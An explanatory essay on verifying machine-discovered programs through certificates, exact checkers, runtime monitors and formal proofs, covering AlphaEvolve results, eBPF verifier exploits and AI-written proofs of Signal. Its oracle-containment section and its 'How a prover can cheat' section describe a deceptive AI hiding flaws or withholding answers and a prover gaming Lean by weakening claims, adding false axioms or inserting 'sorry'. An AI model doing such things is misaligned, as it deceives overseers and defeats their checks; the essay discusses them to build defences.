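A warehouse can catch a schedule that leaves out half its parcels by comparing it with the parcel list. The comparison takes a few lines of code and works however the scheduler arrived at its plan. For some problems, an operator can rely entirely on a check like this. She runs the discovered program in a sandbox, lets out only its answer, checks the answer with simple code she trusts, and deletes the program. An answer that passes is correct even if the program was badly written or contained a hidden trigger.

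The method is practical because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding the factors, but anyone can repeat the multiplication in a few minutes. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra output that lets a simple, trusted checker confirm the answer is correct.

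People who accept a certificate still depend on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the checker, the computer that runs it and the definition of a correct answer, but not the program that found the answer, however long or obscure.

### The 48-multiplication method

The product of two 4 × 4 matrices has 16 entries, and each is a sum of four products, which makes 64 multiplications. Faster methods add entries together before multiplying. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, illustrate this with Strassen's method for 2 × 2 matrices, which uses seven products instead of eight. Two of the seven are

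*p* = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and *q* = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂.

In the sum *p* + *q*, the two terms with *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ cancel. This leaves *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, which is the top-right entry of the product.

Any method of this type for 4 × 4 matrices *A* and *B* is a sum of *r* terms:

*AB* = *L*₁(*A*)*R*₁(*B*)*P*₁ + … + *L*ᵣ(*A*)*R*ᵣ(*B*)*P*ᵣ.

Each *L*(*A*) is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of *A*, and each *R*(*B*) is a weighted sum of the entries of *B*. Each *P* is a grid of 16 weights that determine how much of the product goes into each entry of the result. One term therefore has 48 weights, and a method with 48 multiplications is a list of 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers. A checker can test the list as follows:

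1. It goes through every combination of one entry of *A*, one entry of *B* and one entry of the result. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations.
2. For each combination, it looks up how many times the product of the two entries should appear in that entry of the result. The correct number is 1 in 64 cases and 0 in the other 4,032. Mathematicians call this table the matrix multiplication tensor.
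3. It multiplies the three matching weights in each of the 48 terms and adds up the 48 results.
4. It accepts the method only if all 4,096 sums equal the correct numbers.

This involves about 200,000 terms, which is very little work for a computer. If every sum matches, the method and the ordinary definition of the product are the same formula, so they agree for every pair of matrices.

The program that found AlphaEvolve's method would be much harder to justify. It adjusts the weights in small numerical steps, and Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve produced the program through 15 successive changes to the code. Some of these changes add random noise. Others occasionally replace weights with random values, a step labeled "hallucination" in the code. A reader can trust the 2,304 numbers without knowing why this randomness helps.

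A numerical search produces weights such as 0.49998, so the evaluator rounds each one to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method. Without exact checking, a near miss could look like a record, because an approximate formula can need fewer terms than any exact one. For example, suppose someone claims to write 3*x*²*y* using only two cubes, and offers the formula

((*x* + *εy*)³ − *x*³)/*ε* = 3*x*²*y* + 3*εxy*² + *ε*²*y*³.

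If *ε* is 0.001, the two unwanted terms have weights of 0.003 and 0.000001. A checker that ignores errors below 0.01 would accept the claim, even though an exact formula needs three cubes.

The research organisation Epoch AI has set an open challenge to find a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* specifies that the checker accepts 1/2 as a weight but rejects 0.5, to rule out rounded numbers altogether. A solver who needs complex numbers can use a symbol *t* with a rule such as *t*² = −1, so that the computer can calculate with it exactly.

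### What the number 48 refers to

A checker confirms only the claim that someone wrote into it, and a headline may suggest a different one. Shortly after the AlphaEvolve announcement, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, criticised a sentence in the 2025 paper as confusing. For matrices of ordinary numbers, Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968. It uses the identity

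*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

The product *a*₁*a*₂ depends only on a row of *A*, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it along the row. Similarly, it can calculate *b*₁*b*₂ once for each column of *B*. For 4 × 4 matrices, this method takes 32 multiplications for the entries of the result, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns.

Winograd's identity requires *xy* to equal *yx*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't require this, so the entries can themselves be matrices. A programmer can split a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, split each block the same way, and reach single numbers after five rounds. This takes 48^5, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with about 282 million for Strassen's method. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49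 multiplications already existed but could not be applied recursively. The tensor check covers recursive use because it keeps every entry of *A* to the left of every entry of *B*.

### Cap sets, spheres and circles

FunSearch's cap set of 512 vectors is easy to check exactly, because the entries are small whole numbers. Given the vectors (0, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0), for example, the checker looks for (2, 1, 1), which would complete a line because the entries in each position add up to a multiple of 3.

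Even a checker this simple can contain a mistake. Suppose it uses the length of the list as the size of the set and tests only pairs of different vectors. A program could then return one vector repeated a million times and get credit for a cap set of a million. Adding a line that rejects repeated vectors prevents this. Such mistakes are easier to notice in 20 lines of code than in a large evaluator, and several people can write checkers independently and compare the results.

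Many geometric problems involve square roots, which computers usually store only approximately, but a well-chosen certificate can avoid them. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The exact centres of the spheres would involve square roots, so Novikov and colleagues instead give 593 points with whole-number coordinates, none of them at the origin, and require that no two points are closer together than the farthest point is to the origin. The checker can compare squared distances, which are whole numbers.

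This is enough because the angle at the origin between any two of the points is at least 60 degrees. In the triangle the two points form with the origin, that angle is opposite the side between them, and no other side is longer. We can therefore place a sphere of radius 1 in the direction of each point, with its centre 2 units from the origin, so that it touches a central sphere of radius 1. Because their directions are at least 60 degrees apart, the centres of these outer spheres are at least 2 units apart, so the spheres don't overlap.

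For each pair of circles in a square, the checker compares the squared distance between their centres with the square of the sum of their radii. It also checks that every circle stays inside the square. In good packings many circles touch, so even a small tolerance for overlap affects the result. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) reports a packing of 27 circles whose radii add up to about 2.68598, compared with 2.68535 for a record from 2011. If a checker allowed circles to overlap by 0.0001, each radius could grow by 0.00005, which would raise the total by 0.00135, more than twice the reported improvement. Cognizant's solver therefore ends by rescaling the packing so that it strictly satisfies every condition.

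A separate program that shares no code with the solver confirmed the packing, and Packomania, a website that keeps records for such problems, accepted it. A coding agent built on Claude produced the solver, and the agent had permission to rewrite its own improvement process. That would be a good reason for caution if readers had to run the solver, but anyone can check the packing from its 81 numbers alone. Cognizant also claims that the agent worked out its method without reproducing a published one. Readers can't check that claim in the same way, so they have to rely on the company's own investigation.

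When exact calculation is too slow or impossible, a checker can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and always rounds outwards. For example, if √2 is between 1.414 and 1.415, then 3√2 is between 4.242 and 4.245, which doesn't settle whether 3√2 is greater than 4.2425. The tighter bounds 1.4142 and 1.4143 raise the lower limit to 4.2426, which proves that it is. The checker may be unable to decide, but rounding never makes it accept a false claim. Interval arithmetic generally can't confirm that two distances are exactly equal, so the polygon problem whose tolerance AlphaEvolve exploited needs exact arithmetic.

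### Valid but perhaps not the best

All these checks show that an answer is valid, and none shows that it is the best possible:

| Answer | What the checker compares | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Method with 48 multiplications | 4,096 sums | Whether 47 are enough |
| Cap set of 512 vectors | 130,816 pairs | Whether a larger set exists |
| 593 spheres around one | 175,528 pairs | Whether 594 would fit |
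| 27 circles in a square | 351 pairs and 108 distances to the sides | Whether a better packing exists |

Epoch AI considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. For cap sets, mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions, where it is 112.

A certificate of optimality has to rule out every better answer, and sometimes this is easy. If the items in a bin-packing problem have a total size of 9.3 bins, no packing can use fewer than 10, so a valid packing in 10 bins is optimal. If a program returns a packing in 11 bins, this argument doesn't show whether 10 would have been enough.

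Checking answers one by one also can't prove a claim that covers infinitely many cases. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "generalizer mode" in which AlphaEvolve writes a program meant to produce a good construction for every problem size. The evaluator checks the program's constructions for a range of sizes, and the remaining sizes need a proof.

### Checking every answer in use

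A company that keeps a program running has to check each new answer, whereas a mathematician has to check a cap set only once. The company's check must also be fast enough not to cancel the program's advantage.

A certifying algorithm makes its answers easier to check by returning a certificate with each one. For example, a sorting function can return each item with its position in the original list. The checker confirms that the items are in order, that each one matches the item at its stated position, and that every position appears exactly once. For 1,000 items, this takes 999 comparisons and a few thousand simple lookups. A function that returned an empty list would fail the check. A function that misbehaves only under a rare trigger would also fail the first time the trigger caused a wrong answer.

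Some answers need no extra output, only a clever check. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed matrix product *C* without multiplying *A* by *B*. The checker picks a list *r* of random zeros and ones, calculates *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and compares them. Suppose the correct product is

*AB* = (19, 22; 43, 50),

where the semicolon separates the rows, and the program returns 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from *A*(*Br*) and (22, 51) from *Cr*, and rejects the answer. With *r* = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. Of the four possible choices of *r*, two reveal it.

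If *C* is wrong, at least half of the possible choices of *r* reveal the error, whatever the size of the matrices. This is because the difference *AB* − *C* has some nonzero entry *d*. If the other numbers in *r* stay fixed, changing the one that multiplies *d* from 0 to 1 changes the result for *d*'s row by *d*, so at most one of the two values can give zero and hide the error. After *k* independent trials, the chance of missing an error is at most 2^−*k*.

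Each trial takes about 3*n*² steps for *n* × *n* matrices. When *n* is 1,000, 20 trials take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method, and the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. Unlike a failure rate from random tests, this bound holds for every input, including one that an attacker chose. It holds only if the checker picks *r* after the program has returned its answer, since a program with access to *r* could return a wrong matrix that passes. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the checker needs a tolerance and may miss small errors.

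When an answer fails its check, the company needs another. A runtime monitor is a small program that runs the discovered program with a time limit, checks the result, and switches to an older, trusted program if the result is late or invalid. If the warehouse needs a schedule within 10 seconds and the old scheduler takes 4, the monitor has to stop the new one in under 6 seconds. The company also has to maintain the old scheduler, even if it rarely runs.

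A monitor for a moving machine has to intervene earlier, because the trusted program can't undo a collision. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and slows by 1 metre per second each second when it brakes. At top speed, it needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must start braking when an obstacle is still 2.2 metres away.

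Another approach is to run the check before the program. Borg, for example, uses AlphaEvolve's formula to rank only machines that can run the job. Borg would still need a fallback if the formula failed to return a number.

### Older proposals for restricting an oracle

AI safety researchers proposed similar restrictions for a much more powerful system, an oracle that is more intelligent than its users and may be trying to manipulate them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* summarises ideas that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed at greater length in *Thinking Inside the Box*. One is to let the oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer then conveys at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. A program of 300 lines can hold 96,000 bits, as much as about 60,000 of these answers, so a hostile system has far more room to hide a message or flaw in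 it.

Operators could also reset the oracle after each question, which would prevent some long-term plans. They could put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie would succeed only if all of them told the same one. They could also ask only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, then check a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers. As with Freivalds' method, the operators must choose the sample after the oracle has answered.

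An oracle can answer a thousand test questions correctly and still lie on rare occasions. If it lied once in 10,000 answers, it would have about a 90% chance of passing the test, and it could choose an important question to lie about. Checking every answer would catch these lies, but it's feasible only when the answers are easy to check.

Arbital, a website with articles on mathematics and AI alignment, described an even stricter design called the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. The oracle receives a mathematical statement and looks for a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple checker examines its output, and the users learn only whether the checker found a valid proof. They never see the proof, so it can't be used to manipulate them. If the checker works, a "yes" means the statement has been proved, but a "no" doesn't show that no proof exists, because the oracle may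 have failed to find one or withheld it.

### Are checkable answers useful enough?

The usual objection to such designs is that the safest answers may also be the least useful. A list of provable theorems doesn't cure a disease or protect anyone from a dangerous AI, and a drug company can't use a short program to confirm that a protein will work in patients. People who need answers that can't be checked this way may gradually relax the restrictions until the oracle is no longer safe.

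The objection is weaker for the problems that people now give to program search. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, improved on the best known answer in about 20% of them, and published code for checking the constructions. Cognizant suggests that delivery routes, chip layouts, warehouse storage and staff schedules have the same structure as circle packing, because each involves finding the best value within fixed limits. Cognizant didn't test any of these in its experiment, but a company can check many of their limits with little code.

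It is easy to check that a route visits every customer, but checking that it will be fast requires a traffic forecast, which must then be trusted too. Checkable answers are therefore very useful in mathematics and in problems with clear rules, but they cannot replace drug trials or measurements of a program in use.

### One correct answer among many

A checker accepts every correct answer, so the program decides which one the user gets. The 48-multiplication method, for example, has many equally valid versions. For any invertible 4 × 4 matrices *U*, *V* and *W*,

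(*U*⁻¹*AV*)(*V*⁻¹*BW*) = *U*⁻¹(*AB*)*W*.

A mathematician can therefore transform the inputs, apply the method and then reverse the transformation, which gives a new list of weights with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues used such a transformation to turn AlphaEvolve's method, which needs complex numbers, into one that needs only fractions. A public catalogue at the University of Lille now lists a version without complex numbers.

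Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, present another version that loses less accuracy to rounding. By one of their measures, the limit on the rounding error for matrices of size *n* grows in proportion to *n*^2.628 for the earlier version and *n*^2.335 for the new one. At size 1,024, the new limit is about 7.6 times lower, ignoring constant factors. The new version needs about 21% more operations. Both versions pass the exact check, so a user who cares about accuracy has to measure it separately.

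The choice among correct answers can also affect security. Suppose a company asks a program for a large prime number to use in an encryption key. A checker can confirm that the number is prime, but it can't rule out that the program's author has it on a list. In 2017 researchers found that software in Infineon's security chips generated primes with a special structure, which made many of the keys breakable, including those on hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards. The flaw was accidental, but every one of the numbers could have passed a test for primes. A company can leave the program no choice by picking a random starting number itself and requiring the first prime after it.

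Another proposal is for the operator to limit the program's choice of answers by picking a random rule that only one in *m* possible answers satisfies. The operator accepts an answer only if it is good enough and satisfies the rule. Let *S* be the number of answers that are good enough and *D* the number of those that are dangerous. The chance that at least one dangerous answer satisfies the rule is at most *D*/*m*, and the chance that no good enough answer does is less than *m*/*S*. If *S* is 10^12, *D* is 1,000 and *m* is 10^8, the chance that a dangerous answer satisfies the rule is at most 1 in 100,000, and the chance that no good enough answer does is less than 1 in 10,000.

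Nobody knows how to measure *S* or *D* for a real problem. If no answer appears, the operator may be tempted to relax the rule, and a deceptive system could withhold its answers until she does. The argument that dangerous answers are rare also applies mainly to answers carefully designed to cause harm. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary security flaws are common even in code that works.

The rule is also easy to defeat if it applies to the text of a program. A hostile system could keep changing a meaningless comment in a harmful program until the text satisfied the rule, which would take about 100 million attempts on average. To prevent this, the operator would need answers in a fixed format that leaves no room for meaningless text.

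Checking answers one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. A warehouse scheduler might give the same worker the heaviest parcels every day, even though each day's schedule is valid. A monitor could track the total weight each worker lifts over time, but only if someone thought to include that measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes that scientists often work out many details of an experiment only after seeing initial results. Warehouse managers may likewise learn that they need to track the total only after a worker complains of back pain.

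## Proving properties of the program before it runs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Such a proof can cover all the program's answers before it runs. Without one, each answer has to be checked separately after the program produces it. Like Cole's factors, a proof may take years to find and much less time to check, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program or the proof.

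### Proof-carrying code

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University described how an operating system could safely accept a program from a stranger. Necula set out the general method a year later in *Proof-Carrying Code*:

1. The user publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only from the list it receives.
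2. The producer writes a program, notes what is always true at certain points in it, and supplies a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's own software goes through the program and derives a logical statement, called the verification condition. If this statement is true, the program is safe.
4. A small checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and that the proof establishes the verification condition. Only then does the user run the program.

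For example, suppose a program adds up a list of *n* numbers, which occupy positions 0 to *n* − 1. It starts with *i* at 0. As long as *i* < *n*, it reads the number at position *i* and increases *i* by 1. The producer notes that 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* at the start of every round. The verification condition then has three parts:

- 0 ≤ 0 ≤ *n*, so the note is true at the start.
- If 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* < *n*, then 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, so the program reads a number that is really in the list.
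- If 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* < *n*, then 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n*, so the note is still true in the next round.

All three are easy to prove. Suppose an attacker changes *i* < *n* to *i* ≤ *n*, so that the program also reads the memory just past the end of the list. The second part becomes the statement that *i* < *n* whenever *i* ≤ *n*, which is false when *i* equals *n*, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the program. If the attacker instead makes a change that the old proof still covers, the altered program still obeys the policy.

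Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages a computer should pass on. Each proof needed checking only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further safety checks and were faster than filters made safe in other ways.

The user still has to trust the policy, the software that derives the verification condition, and the checker. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Andrew Appel objected that the software that derives the condition could be very large; one implementation had 23,000 lines. He proposed leaving it out and proving safety directly from a definition of the machine's instructions.

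### A specification for sorting

A program that obeys a policy about memory can still return the wrong answer. To rule that out, the specification has to describe the right answer. A first attempt for a sorting function *f* might be:

for every list *x*, *f*(*x*) is in order.

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification. GenProg's tests had the same gap, and a proof would only confirm that the useless function meets the specification.

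The specification must also require that *f*(*x*) be a permutation of *x*, with every item appearing the same number of times in both. If it required only that every item in one list appear somewhere in the other, the function could turn (3, 1, 3) into (1, 3). For a list of whole numbers, exactly one permutation of the input is in order, so the specification now fully determines the output.

It still leaves out other things that a user may care about:

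- **Running time.** Selection sort and merge sort both meet the specification, although one needs more than 50 times as many comparisons on 1,000 items.
- **Stopping.** Some proofs establish only that any answer the program returns is correct. A program that runs forever never returns a wrong answer, so it passes.
- **Side effects.** The function could sort the list and also send a copy of it to someone else.
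- **Ties.** If a warehouse sorts parcels by weight, two parcels of equal weight can come out in either order. A later program may rely on their original order.

When a search accepts only programs proven to meet a specification, the specification is part of the evaluator, and programs can exploit any gap in it. People can look for gaps before the search by writing down some wrong outputs and checking that the specification rules them out. For a sorting program, these could include an empty list or a list with a missing duplicate.

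### Languages that forbid some behaviour

A suitable programming language can make part of a specification unnecessary. In a language with no instructions for input or output, a function that takes one list of numbers and returns another can't open a file or contact a server, so nobody has to prove that it doesn't leak the list.

In a total language, every program stops. One common rule is that a function that calls itself must pass on a smaller input. Merge sort follows this rule because it calls itself on each half of a list, and each half is shorter than the whole. The rule also excludes some programs that people might want, such as one that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. This program has stopped for every number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always will. A total language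 would reject it unless the programmer added a limit on the number of steps.

A program that is guaranteed to stop may not stop soon. One that takes 2^100 steps would need about 40 trillion years on a machine that performs a billion steps a second, so an operator still needs a time limit.

*Maestro* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that write programs and proofs, applies these restrictions to machine-written code. The agents work in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every proof. The instructions for the agent that writes the code require a program that always stops and forbid features that the kernel can't check. They also forbid slowing the program merely to simplify the proof.

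### The eBPF verifier

The most widely used checker of this sort is probably the eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system. eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A program that reads or writes the wrong memory there could take over the whole computer.

The eBPF verifier checks a program without a proof from the program's producer. It follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the values that each variable could have. If a program reads from a block of 64 bytes, the verifier has to establish that the position is always between 0 and 63. It also has to establish that the program stops, and it rejects the program if it hasn't finished after examining a million instructions. For years it accepted no loops. Programmers often have to rewrite safe code because the verifier can't establish that it is safe.

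The verifier has also accepted dangerous programs. In 2017 Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, found an error in the way it handled certain numbers. A program could put 32 ones into a variable with room for 64 binary digits. The processor filled the remaining places with zeros, which makes the number 4,294,967,295. The verifier assumed that the processor would fill them with ones, which represents −1. The attack then went as follows:

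1. The program compared the variable with −1 and jumped to another section of code if the two differed.
2. The verifier concluded that they were equal, so the jump could never happen, and did not examine the code in that section.
3. On the real machine they differed, so the jump always happened and the unexamined code ran inside the kernel.

An ordinary user could exploit this to take control of the computer. Manfred Paul reported further errors in the verifier's number ranges in 2020 and 2021. In 2023 Google's testing tool Buzzer found a mistake in how the verifier skips paths it treats as redundant. The mistake let a program read and write kernel memory and escape from a container.

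A checker is therefore part of the trusted base, and a mistake in it can undo the guarantee. These attacks were deliberate, but a program search that rewards speed could exploit a similar mistake by chance. If the verifier wrongly calculates that a position is always in range, a candidate that omits its own bounds check will pass and run slightly faster. Several Linux distributions now let only administrators load eBPF programs by default, which protects against hostile users but not against an administrator who loads a faulty program.

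### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labour of writing proofs. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The version for several processor cores remains unverified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains that researchers lack good ways even to reason about the properties they would want to prove for programs that run at the same time.

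Smaller projects also took considerable effort. *Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) reports a proof about WireGuard, a program for private network connections, that needed 3,936 lines of specifications and proof notes for 608 lines of code. The researchers also had to modify the official code, and they did not verify the part that sets up connections and keys.

AI systems have begun to take over much of this work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, which starts from a high-level description of what a library should do, then writes the internal specifications and the proofs. It produced a new proof of an existing cryptographic library without changing the code. The library's own developers had needed three people and five months to write theirs. CryptoProver also verified an encryption routine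 that nobody had verified before. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents moved a verified compiler into Lean in six weeks, following proofs that people had already written for it in another system.

Cryptography is a favourable case for proof because its specifications already exist, whereas no public standard defines a good warehouse schedule. Apple has published proofs that its code for ML-KEM (a method for agreeing on secret keys) and ML-DSA (a method for digital signatures) follows the US federal standards that define them. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes similar work at Microsoft.

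#### Connecting the proof to the code

Many of these projects prove something about a translation of the program. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses existing tools to convert Rust code into Lean. AI provers then try to show that the Lean version meets a specification. The conversion tools have to be trusted, because a mistake in them could produce a correct proof about a different program.

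The same problem arises in program search. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a system that searches for machine learning algorithms and writes Lean proofs about them. A document links the code to the proofs by restating each named part of the code as a mathematical definition, and the Lean file has to follow the document. If one definition restates the accompanying paper instead of the code, or if the document leaves out a line of the program's logic, the proof no longer applies to the code. The system therefore has to run a coverage test and compare the code with the document again before it writes any Lean.

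A researcher at the security company zkSecurity avoids most of this translation by having AI agents write the program directly in a processor's instructions, together with a Lean proof that these instructions are correct. Users then don't have to trust a compiler, but anyone who wants to understand the program has to read very low-level code.

#### Success rates

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models can write a program and prove it correct when they start from a formal specification. It contains 12,504 specifications in three languages:

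| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus fill in many steps of a proof automatically, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them. The problems also differ between languages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the language. Adding a plain-English description did not improve the results much. On the narrower task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

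Verina, another benchmark from 2025, also asks models to write the specification. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the original test, wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a successful Lean proof for 3.6%, with one attempt per task. Newer models are likely to do much better at all three. The checker rejects failed proofs, so they mostly waste computing time. A wrong specification is more dangerous because a program that meets it can pass the check and still behave incorrectly.

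### How a prover can cheat

An AI that earns a reward for accepted proofs has the same reason to exploit its checker as a program that earns a reward for passing tests. Suppose the task is to prove that a sorting function always returns an ordered permutation of its input. A prover with permission to edit the whole file could cheat in several ways:

- It could change "for every list" to "for the empty list", which makes the claim almost trivial.
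- It could leave the claim alone but change the definition of "in order" so that every list qualifies.
- It could add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. With the axiom 0 = 1 it could prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.
- It could insert a placeholder for the missing proof. Lean's placeholder is the word "sorry", and Lean then gives a warning but doesn't reject the file.

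The simplest protection is to prevent the prover from changing the claim it has to prove. In *Maestro*, the coding agent can edit only the sections marked for code, while the specification, the theorem and the list of imported files are fixed. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, so an extra one is easy to spot. *AutoAssumption* includes this check and confirms that the main theorem contains no placeholder.

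*An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026), a mathematics paper prepared with help from ChatGPT and Codex, contains a careful audit. The audit lists the foundations of 25 results and records a digital fingerprint of each source file so readers can confirm they have the same files. According to the paper, text from an AI is not itself evidence that a proof is correct.

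Some additions to the trusted base have legitimate uses. Lean's `native_decide` option runs a long calculation as compiled code instead of checking each step in the kernel. This is much faster, but the user must also trust the compiler. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) therefore offers two versions of its slow calculations, one with this option and one without. Mistakes in the scripts that generated its data don't harm the results, because Lean checks the scripts' output.

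A more determined prover might interfere with the program that reports the result. Independent checkers guard against this by rechecking the finished proof in a separate process. One, lean4checker, runs the contents of a compiled Lean file through the kernel a second time. Another, Comparator, takes the original claim from a file the prover never touched and confirms that the submission proves the same claim using only permitted axioms.

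The kernel could also contain a mistake, as the eBPF verifier did. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a separate implementation of the kernel that can check all of Lean's main mathematical library, taking 20% to 50% longer than the original. An invalid proof is unlikely to pass both versions unless they share an error. Neither can detect when a valid proof proves the wrong claim.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

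On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind published the largest test so far of AI-written proofs about widely used software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. People wrote libsignal, but the same method could apply to a discovered program.

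The agents worked with the compiled program, that is, with the instructions that a processor runs. The framework has four parts:

1. An agent guided by people writes the specifications in Lean.
2. A formal description defines what each instruction does on AArch64, the type of processor found in most phones.
3. A team of agents writes the proofs without human guidance.
4. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

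Chaudhuri and colleagues proved security properties of two parts of the protocol, the PQXDH handshake and the Triple Ratchet. The handshake lets two people agree on a secret key, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means the conversation can become private again after an attacker loses access to a device.

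The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines, although the summary of DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines concern the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions. Lean checks these lines, so people do not have to read them, but they do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read those in about 65 hours, compared with more than 16,000 hours for the proofs, although each line of a specification probably needs more thought than a line of ordinary code.

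Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. If a compiler had added a secret password, as in Thompson's lecture, the password would be in the instructions that the agents had to prove secure. Compilers can also introduce security flaws without any tampering. In *Fast, constant-time, correct*, the cryptographer Bernstein (2025) points to cases where the compiler created a branch that depended on secret data, although the source code had none. An attacker may then be able to learn the secret by measuring how long the program takes. Bernstein uses such failures to criticise a library that advertised itself as formally verified and "free of bugs". A proof about source code can miss this problem, and a proof about machine code covers it only if the specification includes timing.

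#### Testing the specification

The researchers also put two long-fixed bugs back into a separate copy of Signal's code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This was a useful test because a vague specification could have allowed the bugs. However, the test covered only two known bugs, so it gives little idea of how many unknown ones the specification would exclude. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined.

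#### What the proof leaves out

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof concerns a small program, built around the libsignal library, that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. The proof does not cover all of libsignal, though some press reports describe it as a complete proof of Signal's encryption. Libnanews adds that the program was compiled for Linux and that the proof represents low-level cryptographic components by "contracts and assumptions". That is, the researchers assumed that these components behave as described. If one of them has a bug, the proof's conclusion may be false even though every step is valid.

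The version in a phone's app is a different compiled program, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to it. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app. As Tom's Hardware points out, someone could add code that copies messages before the app encrypts them, and this kind of proof probably wouldn't reveal it.

The work took four weeks, and the agents marked about 1% of the code for people to recheck. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports, citing Wired, that the team benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation and that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. That earlier work continues in Signal Shot, a project to verify the protocol and its Rust source code. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, runs the project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation (Lean FRO, 2026).

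Chaudhuri and colleagues spent most of their effort on specifications. Their main lesson, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, was that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Writing specifications for real code also severely tested the published literature on the protocol.

### Can proofs cover the physical world?

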